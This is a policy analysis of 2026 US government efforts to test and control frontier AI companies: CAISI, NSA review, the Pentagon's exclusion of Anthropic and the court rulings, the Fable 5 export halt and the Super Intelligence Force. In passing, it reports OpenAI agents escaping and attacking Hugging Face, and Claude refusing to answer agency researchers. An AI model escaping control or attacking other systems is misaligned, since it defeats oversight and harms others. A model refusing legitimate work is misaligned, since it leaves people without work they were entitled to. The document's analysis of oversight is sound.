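A civilian office was already testing models when Trump signed the order. The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By the spring of 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies then joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI early access to their models. So the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) is wrong to call the June 2026 order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

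CAISI's position weakened soon afterwards. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. A source told Axios that the White House had CAISI take down the announcement of its new agreements. The June order does not mention the centre, but it requires the three lead bodies to consult Commerce through NIST's director. Later reports said CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* traces these reports to the *Wall Street Journal*, which linked the directive to growing fears that people would misuse models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Budd wrote about the reports in a letter published by his office as *CAISI Letter* (2026).

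The administration kept the centre, and CAISI developed the October incident practices with the NSA and CISA under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, which makes it easy to overrule. Chris Fall, its director in the spring, got the job after the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who had held it for four days. Officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. He had given up equity in the company to take the post, so his removal is likely to discourage others with frontier AI experience from joining.

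The best reason to give the NSA this work is its expertise in hacking and codes. But CAISI also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, which the order's benchmark does not cover. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models themselves can do. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that specialists from other agencies can join these tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. The government could therefore use the NSA's skills without putting the agency in charge.

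Some secrecy is reasonable, because adversaries could learn from a public benchmark which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) concedes this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but objects that secrecy also keeps the results from security staff at American companies that run critical infrastructure, and possibly from the model's own developers if they lack clearances. The risk doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. OpenAI publishes its levels of dangerous ability in general terms without revealing its tests, and the government could probably do the same. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", since the rules are secret and voluntary.

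Foreign customers may hesitate to buy a model that the NSA has had for a month, whatever it did with the model, because the agency is known worldwide for mass surveillance. Kosiba has given an assurance that humans will always check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law, but outsiders have to take the agency's word for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in an institution alone. Companies, however, may be more willing to show their most valuable secrets to an agency that is experienced at keeping them.

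The critics have the stronger case on accountability. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. She underrates the intelligence committees' ability to question the NSA in private, but their members cannot tell the public what they learn. A company that thinks its rival got an easier test also has nobody independent to complain to.

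Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a different examiner, partly in response to the companies' complaints. It would be an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would have a significant say in the reviews. They would bring technical knowledge that government testers lack, but would also help write the tests for their own products.

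In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the House alternative, a discussion draft that would give CAISI the permanent basis in law it lacks and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Large frontier developers would have to write and carry out plans to manage risks before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents to CAISI. In exchange, states could not regulate model development for three years. According to Axios, CAISI's own standards would remain voluntary.

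## Pentagon control of private AI companies by contract and emergency powers

The NSA can only ask a company to delay a model, but its parent, the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), is a valuable customer for AI companies and can bar a supplier from defence work. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic from that work after it refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. He had also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. The government gained no ownership of Anthropic in either episode. Two courts have disagreed about whether Hegseth acted lawfully.

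### Who handles AI in the Pentagon

Several offices under Hegseth share the work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has the broadest role. He negotiated with Anthropic, and his office assesses whether an AI supplier is a security risk. The department's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael told a court that his office had taken it over after reorganisations in 2025. Michael could therefore negotiate with a company and then write the report on whether it was a security risk.

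The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office brings AI into use across the department. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The chief information officer can order products removed from the department's networks, and a counterintelligence agency vets companies for secret work. The agency took 18 months to clear Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

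Congress also ordered the secretary, in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to establish a body for the longer term, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are the co-chairs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the head of the digital and AI office, and four under secretaries, among them Michael and the official in charge of the budget.

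The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, up to and including AGI. It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and assess how adversaries might pursue it. It must also draft a strategy covering the money, staff and infrastructure the department would need, and how commanders could override an AI system. The members must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary has until 31 January 2027 to report to Congress and must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's legal authority expires at the end of 2027.

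The section 1535 committee, like Zhou Enlai's committee for the Chinese bomb, brings together people senior enough to settle disputes between departments or services. Zhou's committee could also move engineers and materials, but section 1535 gives the American committee no budget, computers or authority over companies. Its members can plan how the Pentagon would use an AGI built by someone else, but to influence how a company builds one, they would have to go through the offices that write the contracts.

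### Two limits on the use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these users were looser than its terms for the public and allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

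Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once a copy of Claude runs on a defence system, the company can't read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. So the department already had considerable control over the copies it was running. Anthropic could rely only on its contract and whatever tendency to refuse it had trained into the model.

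In the autumn of 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have violated that order.

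Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought the law was written before AI made it possible to learn so much about so many people, so requiring only that surveillance be lawful was too weak a condition. A better model might remove the first objection, but the second would remain until Congress changed the law.

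Hegseth called the concerns understandable but would not let a supplier veto a military decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. Michael gave an example. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

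A commander could hardly wait for that call in the middle of an operation, so the Pentagon had a good reason to want different terms, but a much weaker one to punish the company for refusing them. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

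The two threats contradict each other, since a company can't easily be both too dangerous to use and essential. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would have made refusing more damaging for the company. Amodei refused anyway, in a public statement on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that already depended on it up to six months to stop. A little over an hour after the post, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. A company that made aircraft parts for the military and used Claude only for its payroll would have had to stop using Claude or give up its military work.

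The paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memorandum 2 March, Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Other agencies moved faster. The State Department and the Treasury stopped using Claude within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told Anthropic to stop work. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break, so the department had another supplier.

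### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress enacted section 3252 after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that global supply chains left defence systems open to attack. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company that receives an exclusion notice under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed there on 9 March and brought the rest of its challenge in a California district court the same day.

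| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Does the risk have to involve hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did Hegseth punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

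Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its main technical argument, Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, after the company showed that it could not reach a model once the department was running it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. They conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, so the only remaining difference between Anthropic and other AI developers was whether the government trusted them.

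Lin found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped the law's safeguards. He told Congress that no milder measure would work without discussing any alternatives he had considered, and he relied on Michael's assessment instead of one from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin ruled that Trump and Hegseth had also violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting against it.

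Lin's ruling still left the department free to choose its AI suppliers and end a contract by lawful means. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no constitutional or statutory power to tell agencies to stop using its products. She objected to the reasons for his order and the way agencies carried it out.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the department. In April it refused to suspend the second designation because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas.

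The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company never changed the model again. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer an agency's researchers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the act as requiring malicious intent, as section 3252 does.

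The refusals are a weak example. Lin's ruling describes what seems to be the same case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the majority's general point is sound. A developer shapes what a model will and won't do long before a customer receives it, and the customer may not discover every refusal in testing. This is true of every AI company, so the majority's reasoning could justify excluding any of them.

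That breadth worries contractors. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk if it said it would cut off a customer that didn't pay. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic similarly argues in its petition for a rehearing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every contractor.

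The two readings of "supply chain risk" can both stand because the laws differ. The findings on speech are harder to reconcile because both courts considered essentially the same events. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Anthropic's refusal of Hegseth's terms probably started the dispute, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher. Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing government work, and Hegseth acted only after the refusal. But Michael's memorandum lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level rose.

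Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, which could go to all the judges of the D.C. Circuit. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

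The exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. According to Mondaq, however, contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The exclusion covers defence contracts, so Anthropic can still sell Claude to everyone else. The dispute also didn't stop other parts of the government from working with the company. In April, White House officials discussed with Amodei how they might collaborate on Mythos.

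### How export controls shut off Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with foreign nationals. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), an essay from that month, describes the result as a shutdown of the world's leading model over a weekend. Leicht thinks officials were worried about cybersecurity at home, chose export controls because they had no stronger tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

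A rule about foreigners could have this effect because American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could hardly check the nationality of everyone who used Fable 5, and it would also have had to keep the model from any foreign citizens on its staff. Switching the model off for everyone was probably the only safe way to comply.

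The restriction was temporary. Officials did not disclose the weakness they cited in Fable 5's safeguards. The secrecy may have been justified, because publishing the method would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse the model. But it left customers unable to tell whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous or whether the same method would have worked on its competitors.

The Commerce Department used export controls to stop a commercial product almost at once. The Pentagon's designation let Hegseth exclude Claude from defence work, but he had no lawful way to take it off the market. A company affected by export controls also has less chance of getting a court to intervene, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the general law that lets courts overturn arbitrary actions by agencies. Anthropic had used that general law, among others, to win in California.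 It could still have made constitutional claims against the export controls, but those are usually harder to win.

Pentagon control of AI companies also harms foreign customers. Leicht, who has warned against overreacting to American AI policy, concludes that allies who want real independence would have to build their own frontier model. He outlines a project led by the European Union, Canada and Australia, and admits that some readers will take the plan as proof that such a project could never work.

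### What each power reaches

Each of these powers applies to a different part of an AI company. None would give the Pentagon the arrangement General Groves had, in which contractors ran government-owned plants on his terms.

| Power | Compute | Staff | Weights | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The state can buy or lease it | The state can decide who works on secrets | The state gets a copy to run if the company agrees | No say unless the company agrees |
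| Supply chain exclusion | None | None | The department can remove its own copies | Can keep a product out of defence work only |
| Defense Production Act | Government orders can go first | No power to make people work | Disputed | Disputed |
| Export controls | Can stop chips from going abroad | Can keep foreign staff from controlled technology | Can stop transfers to foreigners | Can halt a release in practice |

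The law is clearest on contracts. The Pentagon may insist on terms that allow "any lawful use" and buy from someone else if a company refuses, but it cannot legally order its contractors to stop all business with a company it dislikes. Hegseth's announcement included such an order. The government's lawyers conceded in California that no statute supported that part, although he never withdrew it.

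The Defense Production Act is well established as a way of obtaining goods, so the president could probably use it to give a government AI project first claim on new chips. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make companies report safety tests. No lawsuit blocked that requirement before Trump revoked it, so it is a precedent for gathering information, but no court has endorsed it.

Hegseth wanted to use the act in a more unusual way, to get Claude without Anthropic's terms of use. An order giving the Pentagon priority would have gained him nothing, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude. He might argue that the act lets the government set the terms of an order it considers essential. Anthropic could reply that the power to demand priority does not include the power to rewrite the contract. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so neither court had to decide between these readings.

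Using the act to change the model would be harder still. If Claude's training made it refuse certain military tasks, it would still refuse them after the contract terms were removed, and the government would need Anthropic's engineers to train a new version. The act's power to set priorities explicitly excludes employment contracts, so the company might have to accept an order while its staff remained free to resign, as Bacher had been at Los Alamos.

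A company could also challenge export controls on a model already sold in the United States. The Commerce Department has a strong claim to control transfers abroad, but a weaker one if its real purpose is to protect American networks from American users. A company might hesitate to sue while it needed the department's permission to sell overseas.

### Control without ownership

Before either episode, the research group Convergence Analysis predicted soft nationalisation, which it expected to make state ownership unnecessary in nearly all cases. It listed thirteen groups of measures, from monitoring and inspections to licences and government-approved executives, and expected officials to choose stronger ones as they grew more worried about national security.

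The group argued against government ownership partly because of its cost. Frontier AI had attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding, and the largest labs are closely tied to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which the government could not realistically buy. The group also expected politicians to fear that a takeover would destroy the competition behind the American lead. If officials could get the security they wanted through rules and contracts, they would have little reason to take over the labs.

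The events of 2026 support the claim about ownership. Even when Trump and Hegseth were furious with Anthropic, they tried to change its terms or cut it off, and the court record contains no sign that they tried to acquire it. The Fable 5 restriction closely resembles a measure on the group's list, a ban on access for certain categories of foreign customers.

The idea that control increased step by step fits these events less well. Within three days, Hegseth went from an ultimatum to one of the harshest penalties available. The Commerce Department stopped a commercial model before the government had finished writing its voluntary testing rules. Some of this control was also temporary. The Fable 5 restriction ended, and Lin's injunction blocked much of what Trump and Hegseth had ordered in February.

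Convergence Analysis also expected officials to choose legally workable measures, and to avoid slowing American AI research unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same. The government itself has admitted that Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic was not legally workable. The Fable 5 restriction is only a partial exception to the expectation about research, since customers lost access to a model but Anthropic could presumably continue its research.

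A more basic problem with treating the Pentagon's designation as a step towards control is that the department loses its influence as a customer when it excludes a supplier. Anthropic kept both of its limits, and the department had to replace a model that Hegseth had just praised. Any gain came from the effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a supplier that has watched Anthropic's year in court may accept "any lawful use" without an argument. This kind of control is hard to measure because there is no order or lawsuit when a company gives in quietly.

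By April 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir had all spoken publicly about the possibility of nationalisation. Officials were reportedly discussing the Defense Production Act again after learning what Mythos could do. A case before the D.C. Circuit raises a more immediate question. The 2018 act is available to executive agencies generally, so if the September ruling stands, officials outside the Pentagon could also exclude an AI company because its model might refuse a task they consider essential.

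## The White House Super Intelligence Force

By the autumn of 2026 the NSA, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had each dealt with AI companies in its own way, and only the president could settle disagreements among the three agencies. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. So far the force is a committee of officials with a report to write, rather than the headquarters its name suggests. Its members can act against a company only through the agencies they already run.

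### An accord, a new word and an announcement

On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended but did not sign. Their companies rent out much of the computing power that AI developers depend on.

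The accord is one page long. Each company promised to monitor its models, during training and in use, for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, would check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board would receive both sets of findings and make sure managers fixed any problems.

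The accord gives nobody the power to enforce these promises, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so a company can presumably choose who checks it. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The promises could have some legal effect even before they are codified. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court hearing a negligence claim might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its rivals had promised to hire one.

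Trump signed Executive Order 14434 the same day. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The new term keeps the old legal definition for now. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a new definition that Congress could adopt. The order puts no duties on companies and contains no penalties. However, Arnold & Porter note that Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY".

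If Congress ever gave an agency authority over "super intelligence", the definition of that term could matter more than the new name. A definition that covered all AI would include spam filters and route planners, while a narrow one might cover only frontier models.

ExecutiveGov reports that the order directed the formation of the Super Intelligence Force, but the order's text does not mention it. The task force therefore has a weaker legal basis than the NSA's role as examiner, which the June order set out in detail. Trump promised in September to create an AI force modelled on the Space Force and to name a "czar" to coordinate agencies. He then announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on a Sunday morning. The White House has released little about the force, and press reports describe a charter in more detail.

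### Four leaders and their agencies

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump named four leaders, who report to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The charter makes Clayton the chair and the other three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times.

Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who, during Trump's first term, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. When Trump appointed him to lead the force, he had been intelligence director for only two months and had no background in the technology industry. As director he is the president's principal intelligence adviser and oversees the budget of the national intelligence programme. But he does not command the NSA, which examines private models, because its director answers to the defence secretary.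 His appointment may still help the intelligence agencies, which have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

Each vice chair runs an office with powers that the task force lacks.

- **Andrew Ferguson** chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can demand documents from a company and sue it for deceptive or unfair practices. It can also order companies to report on how they do business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. If a company advertised the outside audits it had promised in the accord and never held them, the FTC might be able to sue it for deception. The task force can only ask for information.
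- **Emil Michael**, whose Pentagon office assesses whether AI suppliers are security risks, can help shut a company out of defence work. The task force can't cancel a contract or exclude a supplier.
- **Scott Kupor** runs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets many of the rules for federal hiring. It can let agencies skip the usual competition when skills are scarce, and can approve higher pay for jobs they struggle to fill. A headquarters that wanted its own AI researchers would need both, and would still pay far less than the labs. Kupor will know this well, since he was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

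Kratsios and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who lead the Genesis Mission, are not among the four. Trump therefore gave the Energy Department no leading role.

Clayton chairs a task force that includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Vance outranks Clayton, and Hegseth is the boss of one of the vice chairs. Clayton can't give orders to any of the three, whereas Zhou Enlai, as premier, could overrule the ministers on his bomb committee. If Hegseth and Bessent disagree about who should test models, Clayton will have to persuade them or take the dispute to Trump or Wiles. That could make Wiles as important as Clayton, because a chief of staff largely controls what reaches the president.

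The reported charter also lists two outside participants: David Sacks, who had reportedly objected to a longer NSA review of new models, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. A 1972 law generally requires committees that advise the president to meet in public if they have outside members. However, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2005 that the law applies only when the outsiders have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the task force can probably take their advice in private.

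### The report due in February

Trump told the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Its charter reportedly also includes a study of AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, the water supply and biosecurity. Clayton's group must work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FTC to recommend how to respond better to new threats.

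The force has 120 days to report to Trump. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. That is also the legal deadline for the president's next budget request to Congress, so Clayton would have to share his conclusions early if he wanted the request to include money for a new office. The Pentagon's steering committee on AGI, of which Michael is also a member, has a report due to Congress one day earlier.

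The charter's most important question may be whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Labs can currently choose whether to report these, because the incident practices that the NSA and two civilian bodies published in October are voluntary. A lab has good reasons to keep quiet about a breach, since disclosing it could alarm customers and investors or bring restrictions on its model.

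The duty to report attempts to get round safeguards would be the hardest part to put into law. People try to talk models past their safeguards all the time, and if companies had to report every attempt, the few that matter would be hard to find. The duty could also cover attempts by the models themselves, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Those are more alarming, and the company may be the only one that knows about them. A workable rule would need a threshold for reporting, a deadline and an agency with enough technical staff to understand the reports.

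STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group will also consider how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. Those authorities probably don't support a general duty to report, so Congress would have to create one. The closest substitute is the Defense Production Act, but Trump would have to revive the kind of reporting requirement he revoked in 2025.

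Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, manage risk. Banks run their own controls, and the Federal Reserve's examiners check them. The SEC supervises the brokers' self-regulatory body that Bessent wants to copy for AI. The accord similarly combines internal controls with outside audits. Statutes prevent banks from turning examiners away and let the SEC take firms to court, but Clayton has no equivalent powers over AI.

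### The Justice Department's own task force

On 13 October, nine days after Trump's post, Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a memorandum creating a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department. The department announced it on 5 November. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, can chair it on Blanche's behalf. Its members include people from the FBI and from the divisions that handle national security, fraud, antitrust, and criminal and civil cases.

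According to National Law Review, the memorandum gives the group six functions. The group organises the department's AI cases, keeps offices from interfering with each other's investigations, and recommends which offences to pursue first. It also writes guidance for prosecutors, comments on proposed laws, and is the department's main contact with Clayton's task force. It has taken over the staff and open matters of an earlier AI task force from January, which Trump had ordered so that the department could challenge state AI laws in court.

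When the group asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip notice in an emergency, such as an imminent danger to the public or a risk of losing evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that the process should not slow cases down. National Law Review expects that it will, even though prosecutors don't appear to need the group's approval. It adds that the process gives companies' lawyers another office to approach.

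The Justice Department's group shows how a central body with no staff of its own can acquire branches. The department reorganised people it already had, gave the new group a matching name and told it to stay in contact with the central body, so Clayton did not have to hire a lawyer or ask Congress for money. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and others could do the same, which would give Clayton a contact in each who knew what the department was doing about AI.

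But these contacts would work for their own departments. Woodward and Weiss answer to Blanche, who could ignore Clayton's priorities unless Trump told him otherwise. There is also a risk of political interference, because federal prosecutors usually try to keep decisions about individual cases away from the White House, and Clayton's group reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. None of the six functions requires the department to share case details with Clayton, but a company in conflict with the administration, as Anthropic has been, could reasonably worry about who hears of an investigation first.

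### How it differs from the Space Force

Trump's model for the force, the Space Force, also began with an announcement. In June 2018 he told the Pentagon to create it, but it became a separate armed service only in December 2019, when Congress established it in the annual defence authorisation act.

| | Space Force | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute passed by Congress in 2019 | A presidential announcement and a reported charter |
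| Budget | Its own, about $15 billion in fiscal 2021 | Trump announced none |
| Personnel | About 16,000 military and civilian staff at the start | Officials who keep their existing jobs, and two outsiders |
| Command | A four-star general who belongs to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and answers to the Air Force secretary | A chair who coordinates agencies he does not run |

The Space Force could start quickly after Congress voted to create it because the Air Force already had a space command with bases, satellites and people in uniform. Congress mostly reorganised existing units. The government has no such units in frontier AI. It could still merge the NSA's AI Security Center, the Commerce Department's model testers and some of the Energy Department's AI teams into one agency, but that agency would be much better at examining models than at building them.

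The Space Force recruits, trains and equips people for space operations, while a separate military command directs most of those operations. A government could split responsibility for AI the same way, with one body to develop or test models and another to decide how the armed forces use them. That would keep the job of judging whether a model is safe away from the people most eager to deploy it.

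### Two Democrats and the administration's answer

Lori Trahan, the Democrat who helped draft the House bill on AI testing, told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public relations exercise.

The administration replies that companies can largely police themselves and that a slowdown would help China. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Clayton presents American leadership as a safety measure. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" because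 the country that leads will be better able to deal with the dangers. Trump adds that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology.

Trahan's objection is hard to answer, because the next president could abolish the task force as easily as Trump created it. Companies might also put less effort into cooperating with a body that may not survive the next election. Gottheimer's question can't be answered until the report comes out, although an administration that only wanted publicity had little need to raise mandatory breach reporting.

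Clayton's argument has some force against rules that would bind only American labs, but less against a duty to report breaches. Reporting would take a lab little time and could help the government stop foreign spies from stealing the technology behind the American lead. The appeal to law enforcement applies better to criminals and hostile states than to the incidents that made the task force urgent. No one at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and hacking laws generally require intent, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

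### What would make it a headquarters

Trump could make the task force much stronger without Congress. He could tell cabinet members to treat Clayton's decisions as the president's own, so that with one ruling Clayton could use both the Commerce Department's export controls and the Pentagon's contracts to pressure the same company. This would be similar to how Zhou's committee worked, and it could probably halt a release, at least until a court intervened. But it would depend entirely on Trump's continued backing, and Clayton would still rely on the NSA or the companies to tell him which models were dangerous.

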